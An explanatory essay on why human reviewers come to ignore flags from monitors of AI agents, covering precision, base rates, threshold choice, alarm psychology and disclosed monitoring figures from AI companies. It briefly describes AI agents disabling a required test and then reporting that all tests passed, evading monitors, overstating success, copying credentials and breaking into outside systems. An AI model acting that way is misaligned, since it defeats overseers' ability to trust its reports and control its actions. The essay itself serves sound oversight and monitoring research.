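# How people learn to discount an entire source of AI warnings

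## What it means to discount a source of warnings

Source discounting means giving a warning less weight, or none, because of who or what sent it, regardless of what the warning says. People do this with car alarms and nervous colleagues, usually after many false warnings. AI companies now use automated systems to monitor their AI agents (programs that use language models to carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision). These systems send warnings to people, who can discount them in the same way.

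Suppose a reviewer at an AI company receives forty warnings about AI agents from one monitoring system over two weeks and reads them all. None turns out to be a real problem. One agent deleted files, for example, but they were its own temporary files, and another used a password it had permission to use. When the forty-first warning arrives, she closes it unread and misses a real problem. The agent had disabled a test it had been told to keep, then reported that every test passed.

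### From an agent's action to a reviewer's screen

A monitor is a system, often an AI model, that examines an AI system's behaviour and raises a flag when something looks wrong. A flag is true if it points to a real problem and false otherwise. The reviewer is the person who receives flags and decides whether to open, dismiss or escalate them.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies usually monitor the agents they use internally. The agents do work that includes safety research and model training, and a separate model reads transcripts of what they did. People review whatever that model flags as suspicious, judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond. The concern is that a misaligned agent, one with aims its developers did not intend, could use its access for sabotage. "Offline" means that the monitor reads the transcript after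 the agent has acted, so if a flag goes unread for a week, the behavior it describes is at least a week old.

Outside companies that use OpenAI's models can receive flags too. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, the monitor checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when the stakes are high, such as when it transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The developer receives a message containing only an identification number. The developer's software must then fetch the alert, which gives at most a category of concern, and find the matching work in the developer's own records. OpenAI says a flag means the agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. Checking whether a flag is correct therefore takes work, which a reviewer can avoid by dismissing the flag on sight.

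Most flags inside the large companies never reach a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures published by Anthropic, whose monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, or one flag in two thousand. Automated filters and AI-written summaries come between the monitors and the reviewers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators working inside a company should examine this process, including how many flags the filters discard before a reviewer could see them and how quickly someone reads the rest. A true flag can be lost at any of these points, but a reviewer's trust in the monitor plays a direct part only at the last, when a person reviews the flags that remain.

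### The four outcomes

A monitor either flags a case or does not, and the case either contains a real problem or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe monitor evasion in about 2% of them and severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) tested monitors on a different set of transcripts and different misbehaviour (gaming a task's scoring, or deliberately underperforming). The best monitors caught 80–90% of the bad cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Combining the figures from both papers, with a catch rate of 85%, gives a roughly realistic example for 10,000 sessions, though it does not measure any actual deployment.

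| | Real problem (200 sessions) | Harmless (9,800 sessions) | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises a flag | 170 hits | 490 false alarms | 660 |
| Monitor stays silent | 30 misses | 9,310 correct silences | 9,340 |

The base rate is the share of all examined cases that contain a real problem, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The hit rate is the share of real problems that the monitor flags, 170 in 200, or 85%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 490 in 9,800, or 5%. Precision, which alarm researchers call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are true, 170 in 660, or about 26%.

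The false positive rate and the share of flags that are false are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. A developer may report a 5% false positive rate while a reviewer complains that three in four flags from the same monitor are false, and both are right. The gap comes from the base rate, since harmless sessions in this example outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, and it widens as problems get rarer.

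Precision is also what people learn on the job. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that operators can learn roughly how often an alarm is right, but not its hit rate or false positive rate. That seems even more likely for someone reviewing AI agents. She discovers false flags when she opens them, but she doesn't learn about the 30 misses unless somebody looks for them. A monitor can therefore catch 85% of the problems and still seem mostly wrong to her.

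The remaining quantity is the threshold, the level of suspicion at which the monitor raises a flag. The designer usually chooses it. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) notes that a looser threshold produces more false alarms and a stricter one more misses. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a stricter threshold cuts the false positive rate in the table from 5% to 1% and the hit rate from 85% to 60%. The reviewer now gets 218 flags, a third as many as before, of which 120 are true. Precision roughly doubles, to 55%, but the monitor misses 80 problems instead of 30. Switching to another AI model may not avoid this trade-off. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which compared 22 language models as monitors, reports a systematic trade-off between misses and false alarms across most of them.

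### Compliance, reliance and the cry-wolf effect

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* named two ways people can respond to a monitor, and alarm research still uses those names. Compliance means acting on a warning, and reliance means refraining from action or checking while there is no warning. A reviewer who pauses an agent because of a flag is complying, while a company that never samples unflagged transcripts because it assumes the monitor would have flagged any problem is relying. Because monitoring can miss things, OpenAI advises its customers not to rely on it too much and to keep other safeguards, such as human approval for consequential actions.

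Dixon and colleagues set out the theory that false alarms and misses damage different responses. False alarms should reduce compliance, so people respond to warnings slowly or stop responding, while misses should reduce reliance, so people go back to watching the raw data themselves. The cry-wolf effect is the loss of compliance after false alarms, which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied in experiments published in 1984.

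Much of the research on alarms concerns people who must respond before they can tell whether an alarm is true. Manzey and colleagues give the example of an icing alert in a cockpit. In other settings, people can cross-check a warning, which means looking at other evidence to see whether it is true before responding. Reviewers of AI agents can usually do this, because they can read the transcript. Their main decision is often whether to check at all, so findings about operators who could not check apply to them only in part.

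Source discounting overlaps with the cry-wolf effect but differs from it. The cry-wolf effect is a change in behaviour that an observer can time, and source discounting is one possible reason for that change. Source discounting can also arise without any experience of false alarms, as when a new reviewer hears on her first day that nobody bothers with a certain monitor.

Discounting a source is not always a mistake. If the monitor that raised forty false flags had the 26% precision given in the table, and each flag were independent of the others, a run of forty false flags would happen less than once in 100,000 tries. The reviewer was therefore right to conclude that the monitor's precision was much lower than 26%. But a monitor with 5% precision would produce such a run about one time in eight, and one in twenty of its flags would be real. If opening a flag takes fifteen minutes, she would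 spend an average of five hours for each real problem found. That may be a poor use of her time if the problem is a careless progress report, but finding an agent that is copying credentials is worth five hours.

Manzey and colleagues attribute this sort of weighing to a purely rational operator who cannot cross-check alarms. Such an operator answers every alarm when precision is above a certain cut-off and ignores every alarm when it is below. The cut-off depends on the benefits and drawbacks of responding. Ignoring every alarm can therefore be sensible, but this conclusion depends on the flags looking alike. If a flag's text shows whether it concerns a deleted temporary file or a disabled test, a reviewer who judges it by its sender alone is ignoring available evidence.

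### Other reasons why flags go unheeded

When nobody acts on a flag, the records look much the same whatever the reason, so three other explanations are easy to confuse with source discounting.

Someone who discounts a source of warnings notices a flag, registers where it came from and decides to dismiss it. In habituation, by contrast, the response to a repeated signal fades until the person no longer notices it, as when an office worker stops hearing the ventilation. A reviewer whose inbox fills with identical grey notifications may stop seeing them in the same way, without having formed any opinion about whether they are true. Repetition is enough to cause this, so reviewers could stop noticing warnings even from a monitor with perfect precision if it sent the same-looking message often enough.

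An overloaded reviewer might trust the monitor completely but have no time to read its flags. Pistillo and colleagues describe how this could happen suddenly. If an incident set off 5,000 flags and staff kept reading 50 a week, the queue would take almost two years to clear, even if every flag were accurate. They accept that people could work faster in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough.

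In the example, the reviewer correctly dismissed the first forty flags after opening them, looking at the evidence and finding nothing wrong. When precision is 5%, careful reviewers should dismiss 95% of flags, so a high dismissal rate doesn't prove that they have stopped paying attention. A reviewer can also examine a flag honestly and misjudge it, which need not involve distrust of the source.

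The term "alert fatigue", popular in computer security, combines several of these. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, say that it emerges when any of three quantities passes what a site can tolerate: the false positive rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, or the decline in analysts' accuracy over a shift. This is a reasonable description of a team in trouble, but it does not tell a manager what to repair. The survey also mentions that analysts under pressure adopt blanket suppression rules, which automatically silence a whole class of alerts. When such a rule targets everything from one tool, it builds source discounting into the software and keeps operating in quiet weeks, when analysts would have had time to look.

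The causes of wrong dismissals are hard to tell apart from outside. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that human reviewers in some cases wrongly dismissed flags on training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say whether the reviewers had come to distrust the monitors, were rushed, or checked the flags and misjudged them. Overload is at least plausible, because by that spring the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Anthropic plans to set stricter criteria for dismissing a flag and to work on improving the monitors' precision.

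The other incident came before OpenAI's own models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and that a monitoring tool had alerted it on June 27. CyberScoop adds that the run continued and that OpenAI took the affected service offline only after the service failed on July 4. Neither account explains the delay or shows that people ignored the monitor because of earlier false alarms.

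The reason reviewers dismiss warnings matters because a remedy for one cause can be useless or harmful for another. More staff will help with overload, but a reviewer who no longer trusts a monitor will ignore its flags just as readily when they have time to check them. Changing how flags look may break habituation, but it will probably only annoy someone who already thinks the monitor is wrong. An order to take every flag seriously could soon replace discounting with overload. Reviewers who are right to dismiss flags don't need correcting, though the monitor may.

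Ordinary records can help show whether reviewers are overloaded or discounting a source. Overload is the likelier explanation if flags from every monitor go unopened and the backlog shrinks whenever traffic falls. If reviewers open other monitors' flags promptly but leave one monitor's unread even in slow weeks, they are probably discounting it, and they may have good reason to. The deployer then has to work out when dismissing a source is reasonable, when it is dangerous, and how to get a true flag read before the damage is done.

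## Estimating how many of a monitor's flags will be false

Before a reviewer opens any of a monitor's flags, a deployer can use the base rate, the hit rate and the false positive rate to estimate what share of them will be false. If real problems are rare enough, most flags will be false even when the monitor makes very few mistakes.

### The precision formula

A true flag has to come from a case with a real problem, so the share of all cases that produce one is the base rate multiplied by the hit rate. False flags come from the harmless cases. These make up one minus the base rate, and the monitor flags a fraction of them equal to its false positive rate. Dividing the true flags by all flags gives the precision:

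precision = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [(base rate × hit rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 sessions, 10 of which contain a real problem. The monitor has a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 5% for the best monitors in the MALT tests. It catches 9 of the 10 problems. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless sessions, which is about 1,000. So about 9 of every 1,009 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%. If each flag takes fifteen minutes to check, reviewers spend about 28 hours for every real problem they find.

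Raising the hit rate would barely help, since catching all 10 problems would increase precision only to 1.0%. The false positive rate matters far more. To reach 30% precision at the same hit rate, the monitor could raise at most 21 false flags alongside its 9 true ones, a false positive rate of about 0.002% (21 in 999,990). That would mean eliminating 98% of its false flags without losing a true one.

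The base rate matters as much as the false positive rate, and the deployer usually can't change the base rate. With one real problem in 10,000 sessions, the original monitor would have a precision of about 8%. With one in a million, its precision would be 0.09%. On a test set where half the cases are bad, it would be 99.9%. A precision figure from a developer's test set is therefore of little use to a deployer unless the developer also reports what share of the test cases were bad.

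### The same problem in computer security

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the formula to the same problem in software that monitors computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, producing 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million were suspicious.

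Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At that rate, a detector that caught a more realistic 70% of intrusions would have 58% true alarms. If the false alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% of alarms would be true. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of intrusions. He also believed, but did not test, that if only a low share of alarms were true, the person on duty would soon learn to ignore them all, even if there were few enough to investigate.

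He also worked out how far to trust the absence of a flag. When problems are rare, nearly every unflagged case is harmless, whatever the monitor's hit rate. In the million-session example, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999% of sessions, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a monitor works.

Axelsson admitted that his base rate was a guess. He expected it to fall over time, because faster computers would produce more log records without attracting proportionally more intruders. This may not hold for AI agents. Their problems arise in the sessions themselves, so doubling the number of sessions could double the number of problems. Precision would then stay the same, but reviewers would have twice as many flags to read.

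Measurements from security operations centres (the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks) show how low precision can be in practice. Ndichu and colleagues cite a finding that only about 0.01% of one centre's daily alerts were linked to true attacks. The figure comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts recorded at an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. It suffered 11 successful attacks in that time, and the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of them.

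The 0.01% figure depends heavily on what counts as a true alert. Yang and colleagues counted only attacks that succeeded. At least another 27% of alerts came from attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", meaning the alert correctly matched its rule but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives*, likewise found that practitioners attributed most of their supposed false positives to benign triggers.

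For a monitor of AI agents, the definition of a true flag could change the answer even more. A security team learns little from a stranger's failed break-in, since strangers try all day. A failed attempt at sabotage by a company's own agent would be alarming, and most deployers would want to count that flag as true. If failed attempts counted, the supercomputing centre's precision would be at least 27%. So the 0.01% is good evidence that reviewers get swamped when the events they are looking for are rare, but it is a poor forecast for any particular AI monitor. It also comes from a single research site with an unusually open network.

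### Choosing a threshold

A designer who can't build a better monitor can still change its threshold. As Axelsson notes, the hit rate and false positive rate are both 100% for a detector that flags everything and 0% for one that flags nothing. The table shows how three invented settings between those extremes would perform on the million sessions.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Missed problems | Precision |
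|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 100% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Strict | 50% | 0.002% | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20% |

The strict setting produces a manageable 25 flags for reviewers, but it misses half the problems. Its precision is also below 30%, because tightening the threshold removed true flags along with the false ones.

A change to one of Anthropic's own monitors had a similar effect. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compares a monitor that answered immediately with a later version that reasoned in writing first. The later version flagged 100% of synthetic dangerous transcripts, up from 92%. The share of ordinary internal traffic flagged more than tripled, from 0.3% to 1%, though the traffic itself may also have changed between the two measurements.

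Designers have good reason to accept many false flags in exchange for missing fewer real problems. Suppose that missing a real problem does as much harm as 1,000 needless reviews. Then a case is worth flagging whenever the chance of a real problem is above about one in a thousand, so the designer should send reviewers some flags that are almost certainly false. Designers probably have a self-interested reason too, since they will have to answer for a missed catastrophe, while the reviewers lose the time spent on false flags. But this calculation holds only if reviewers keep opening flags however few are true. If they stop, they will miss real problems that the monitor flagged.

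OpenAI uses a monitor that can pause long-running agents and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the first version of the safeguards was "deliberately conservative", and the company has since tuned them to interrupt less without weakening them. The paper gives no counts from before or after the tuning, so outsiders can't tell how much precision improved or whether the hit rate fell.

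The threshold can also depend on how much time reviewers have. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, argue that a fixed cut-off usually produces too many alerts or too few. They rank security alerts by risk instead, so that analysts can start at the top and stop when they run out of time. Across eight sets of alerts, their method ranked a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average. That is good, but a true alert in a queue with 1,000 false ones would still have about 80 of them above it on average.

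### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to Shapiro's *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (2026), the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did on a task) over about five months and rated the severity of each within 30 minutes of its end. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to the company's safety oversight and security incident teams. None triggered the highest severity, which OpenAI keeps for rare dangers such as coherent scheming. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports the same numbers, and both accounts say that many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour.

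If the monitor reviewed at least 20 million trajectories, 1,000 alerts amount to at most 0.005% of them. The false positive rate in the formula can't have been much higher than that at moderate severity, even if every alert was false. That is not far from the 0.002% in the example, and it reflects a strict threshold that produced fewer than 50 alerts a week.

However, the monitor's precision could still be almost anything. Calculating it requires the number of red-team alerts and the number of remaining alerts that reviewers confirmed, and Shapiro's article gives neither. The hit rate is also unknown. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported themselves, but people tend to report conspicuous cases, and OpenAI says it can't yet confidently estimate how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

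Anthropic discloses more about the stages between monitor and reviewer. One of its two monitors flags 1.2% of the internal traffic it examines, and the other flags about 1%. These rates are several times higher than those Pistillo and colleagues compiled, which were one or two transcripts in a thousand, perhaps because the figures count different units. A further filter discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that sees both the agent's instructions and its output. Anthropic says this process found several of the most important dangerous actions by Mythos Preview, but it doesn't say how many of the roughly 50 trajectories that people read each week contained a real problem.

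Monitors also miss problems in traffic they don't examine. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that one monitor examines 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. Random sampling doesn't change precision, because it removes true and false flags in the same proportion, but it sharply lowers the hit rate. If the monitor in the million-session example examined 0.2% of sessions, it would raise about two flags, nearly always false, and would almost certainly miss all ten problems. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had since expanded its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, which should catch more problems and produce more flags.

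Two searches of old records come closer to showing how many flags were true. After its models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic (2026) searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which involved seven runs, and no others as serious. Fewer than one in a million of the transcripts that the scan flagged therefore involved an incident that serious. That rate would be very poor for a live monitor, but Anthropic made the scan broad on purpose and did not ask people to read its results.

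The other search was for misuse by people. Anthropic had left its biological-weapons filters off for about 133 million exchanges on platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that an AI model later reviewed the exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. As with OpenAI's alerts, tests and internal work can make up much of the count, and treating them as true flags would make precision look much better than it is in ordinary use.

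### What to measure before launch

The deployer has to decide what counts as a case, such as an action or a session, before measuring anything. If a monitor checks every action separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, a harmless session of 100 actions has a 9.5% chance of producing at least one flag, assuming the errors are independent. The deployer should also decide in advance whether to count benign triggers, failed attempts and staged tests as true, because nobody can interpret the precision figure if reviewers settle this flag by flag.

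The false positive rate is the easiest of the three quantities to measure. The deployer can run the monitor on ordinary traffic for a few weeks without sending its flags to the usual reviewers, then have someone check what it flagged. The sample must be large, because a monitor that raises no flags in 1,000 harmless sessions could still have a false positive rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 false flags per million such sessions. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.002%, the deployer would need about 150,000 harmless sessions without a flag.

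Measuring the hit rate requires cases known to be bad, which usually means staging them. Staged cases may be easier to catch than real ones. Shapiro reports that OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage the company's code, but that OpenAI considered the test unrealistically simple in many ways. The deployer should also test the whole path from session to reviewer. If the monitor catches 90% of problems and a later filter forwards 80% of those, reviewers see only 72%. Anthropic tested its filter by inserting five staged transcripts into a day's traffic, and four reached the final stage. Four out of five is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic also says it regularly updates this filter without checking how many real problems the new version discards.

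The base rate is the hardest number to estimate. If one session in 100,000 contains a real problem, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none 99% of the time. A deployer will usually have to calculate precision for a range of plausible base rates and staff for the worst of them. Past incidents can help set the range, but they include only problems that somebody found. For example, Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a group that also had internet access, and one of the four incidents was in that group.

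After launch, the deployer can estimate precision directly from reviewers' verdicts, which requires a complete log of flags and decisions. Customers of OpenAI's monitoring have to keep their own log, since OpenAI warns that its alerts are not a full audit history.

The number of true flags limits how exact the estimate can be. In the million-session example, 9 true flags in 1,009 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 1.7% for the share of flags that are true. If reviewers read only a random 100 of those flags, they have a 39% chance of finding no true ones. Finding none is weak evidence that a monitor is useless. Anthropic's staff found nothing clearly concerning in 62 transcripts, but a process with a precision of nearly 5% would give that result one time in twenty.

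These intervals assume that the flags are independent, and often they aren't. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, an intruder on one compromised server set off 1,069 alerts by trying to log in to other machines. An analyst who counted those as 1,069 independent true flags would be far too confident in the precision estimate. A deployer should count incidents as well as flags. Estimating precision to within roughly a factor of two takes about ten independent true flags, and if precision is 0.9%, reviewers must read more than a thousand flags to find that many.

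## Predicting which flags reviewers will act on

After estimating a monitor's precision, a deployer needs to predict how reviewers will respond to its flags. In experiments on alarms, people consistently respond less often, or more slowly, when a smaller share of alarms are true. These experiments are less useful for predicting what any one reviewer will do, because people facing the same alarm adopt very different strategies. Responses also depend heavily on how much people lose by responding and by ignoring a real problem, and a reviewer's losses may differ from her employer's.

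### How responses change with precision

In 1995 David Getty and colleagues measured how quickly people responded to warnings of differing precision. According to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick when precision was 0.39 or higher and clearly slower at 0.25, the lowest value tested. Responses therefore slowed somewhere between those two values, but the experiment used only one task and one set of rewards, so 0.39 may not be a safe level in other settings.

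Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often and how fast people responded to alarms. They interrupted 138 undergraduates during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. For example, when a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of them. Psychologists call this probability matching. The other 10% or so of students responded to all the alarms or to none.

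Probability matching produces more mistakes than an all-or-none strategy. If 75% of alarms are true and all alarms look alike, someone who answers every one is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random three quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives a similar example, in which a person who is right 60% of the time has an aid that is right 70% of the time. Accepting the aid's advice half the time makes the person right 65% of the time, compared with 70% for always accepting it.

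Both calculations assume that people can't tell good warnings from bad ones. A reviewer who can tell them apart by reading a flag's text may do better than any fixed strategy.

### An experiment with alarms nobody could check

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows how much individuals differ. They asked 56 students to operate a simulated chemical plant. About six containers of finished product arrived each minute, and an automatic system showed a red light if it classified a container as faulty and a green light otherwise. Students had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, and they could not inspect it. Meanwhile, they had to keep ordering chemicals, which required mental arithmetic. A correct decision about a container earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and a correct order earned 1.5. The points determined a bonus of up to €8 on top of a basic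 €7.

Every student's alarm had a hit rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%. The researchers varied only the base rate of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, which moved precision from 0.1 to 0.9. Each student practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then saw the alarm's true record. So before they started two blocks of 100 containers each, the students knew roughly how often the alarm would be right.

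In the second block, students responded to about 16% of alarms when precision was 0.1 and to almost all of them when it was 0.7 or 0.9. The sharpest rise came between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.5 and below, the average response rates looked like probability matching, but individual students used different strategies. The table shows how many students ignored at least 90% of alarms, how many responded to at least 90%, and how many fell in between. Manzey and colleagues report mostly totals, so the split between the three lowest-precision groups is inferred from their statistical tests.

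| Precision | Base rate | Students | Ignored nearly all | Responded to some | Responded to nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 18% | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 54% | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored nearly all of them, 16 responded to some and 3 responded to nearly all. The scoring explains much of this, because both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty, which made ignoring an alarm the better choice whenever precision was below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, responding and ignoring had the same expected penalty, but ignoring alarms left more time to order chemicals. The groups with lower precision did complete more orders.

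The 16 students who responded to only some alarms did worse than they could have. At a precision of 0.3, they responded to 47% of alarms on average. If they chose which ones at random, they would have been right about 51% of the time, compared with 70% if they had ignored every alarm. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students were reluctant to ignore alarms and compromised.

The students also rated how much they trusted the alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey analysed these ratings, for what appear to be the same 56 people, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* How often students responded correlated more strongly with the precision they thought the alarm had (0.65) than with their trust in it (0.35), and trust did not explain the link between perceived precision and responses. Trust was lowest at a precision of 0.5, where it was hardest to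 predict whether an alarm was correct. Students in the 0.1 group ignored most alarms but reported somewhat more trust, possibly because they could rely on the alarms to be wrong.

Wiczorek and Manzey measured trust with a single rating scale, which may have missed some of what people mean by the word. Even so, a deployer who wants to predict reviewers' behaviour should probably ask them both whether they trust a monitor and what share of its flags they think are true.

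The general pattern probably applies to AI safety monitors, but the percentages may not. Reviewers can usually read the transcript, whereas these students could not inspect a container. The students lost as much for a false alarm as for a miss, responding took only a few clicks, and they never faced a precision as low as the 0.9% in the million-session example. The share of people who choose an all-or-none strategy also varies widely between experiments, with about 10% in the study by Bliss and colleagues and 63% in this one (35 of 56, counting all five groups).

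### When a flag is worth acting on

A deployer can work out what reviewers ought to do with a flag and compare that with what they have reason to do. The simplest case is acting on a flag without checking it, for example by setting software to pause an agent whenever the monitor flags it. Let p be the precision. Acting on every flag wastes the cost of a false alarm on a share 1 − p of flags. Ignoring every flag incurs the cost of a miss on a share p. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

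p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm,

which rearranges to

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

In the chemical-plant experiment the two costs were equal, so the cut-off was 50%. The cut-off falls quickly as misses become more expensive. If a needless pause costs a company $200 in lost work and ignoring a real problem costs $100,000, the cut-off is about 0.2%, so pausing an agent on every flag would save money even at a precision of 0.9%.

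Reviewers of AI agents usually have the option of checking first. A check costs the same whether the flag is true or false, but it averts a loss only if the flag is true. If a check always reveals the truth, it is worth making when

p × loss averted > cost of a check.

In the million-session example, the monitor raises 1,009 flags, of which 9 are true. Suppose each check costs $50 and each real problem found saves $100,000. Checking every flag then costs about $50,000 and saves $900,000, about 18 times the cost. Checking would break even at a precision of 0.05%, or one true flag in 2,000.

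The same costs can help designers choose a threshold. The loose setting in the earlier table catches all ten problems but raises 10,010 flags. Checking them all would cost about $500,000 and avert $1 million in losses. But the loose setting finds only one more problem than the middle setting and needs 9,001 more checks, which cost about $450,000, so the middle setting is better. The middle setting is also better than the strict one, because it finds four more problems for about $49,000 of extra checking. Designers should compare the cost and benefit of the additional flags, since a setting can be worthwhile on average even when many of its flags aren't worth reading.

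The answer is only as reliable as the estimate of the loss averted. If the monitor reads transcripts after the agent has finished, some of the damage may already have happened. Reviewers may also open the right flag and miss the problem. If they recognise half of real problems and can still prevent half of the loss, each check is worth about $220, which is still more than it costs. If a typical problem is a careless progress report that costs the company $1,000, a check is worth only about $9, and reviewers should skip these flags. At this precision, checking pays only if it saves more than about $5,600 per real problem.

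### Whether ignoring a poor source is a mistake

Even when checking every flag saves the company money overall, a reviewer may have good reason to skip them. At fifteen minutes a flag, she can check 32 in an eight-hour day. If 0.9% are true, she will find no true flags on about three days out of four. If her manager judges her by how many flags she closes, each careful check lowers her score. Dismissing all 1,009 flags unread would take little time, and she would be wrong about only nine of them. The losses from those nine would fall mainly on the company, perhaps months later, and it may never trace them back to her.

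The rule for checking also applies to the reviewer if it uses what she herself stands to lose. Suppose she would mind being blamed for a missed problem as much as falling 100 checks behind, and thinks the chance of blame is one in two. A check is then worth making for her only if precision is above 2%, while the company's break-even point is 0.05%. If precision is between those figures, skipping flags is reasonable for the reviewer but bad for her employer.

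Whether this counts as an error therefore depends on whose losses matter. Manzey and colleagues consider it rational for people who can't check alarms to ignore low-precision ones, but only if misses are not dramatically worse than false alarms. Where misses are much worse, as in aircraft and power plants, they recommend clear and binding orders to respond to every alarm. A similar order might help with AI monitors, but it would conflict with a speed target, so the deployer would have to give reviewers enough time for each check and stop counting false flags as wasted work.

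Reviewers can also misjudge a source. They may estimate its precision from too few flags, or assume that every problem it finds is trivial because the first few were. A reviewer who stops opening flags altogether won't find out whether the monitor has improved. Reading a small random sample would keep her estimate current, even if the rest weren't worth checking.

People can give a warning too much weight as well as too little. In Meyer's experiment *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but they kept responding to uninformative ones throughout. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) calculates how well a person and a warning system can perform together. The system may help very little even when used ideally, and if the person gives its warnings the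 wrong weight, they may perform worse than they would without it. Teaching reviewers to trust the monitor more could therefore do harm.

### The effect of workload

A busy reviewer has more reason to skip a check, because the same fifteen minutes could go to something else. Experiments suggest that people respond this way. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Bliss and Dunn in which a heavier workload significantly strengthened the cry-wolf effect. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation that also studied 138 students, found that the difficulty of the main task and the urgency of the alarm changed response rates modestly. In the later experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students who could check alarms checked most of them even at a precision of 0.1, until another task made them busier.

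That last result suggests that low precision alone may not make reviewers of AI agents ignore flags, provided they have time to read the transcripts. Findings from air traffic control also raise doubts about how strong the cry-wolf effect is in real workplaces. But the students checked containers for just a few minutes, so they had little chance to grow tired of it, and each check took them seconds.

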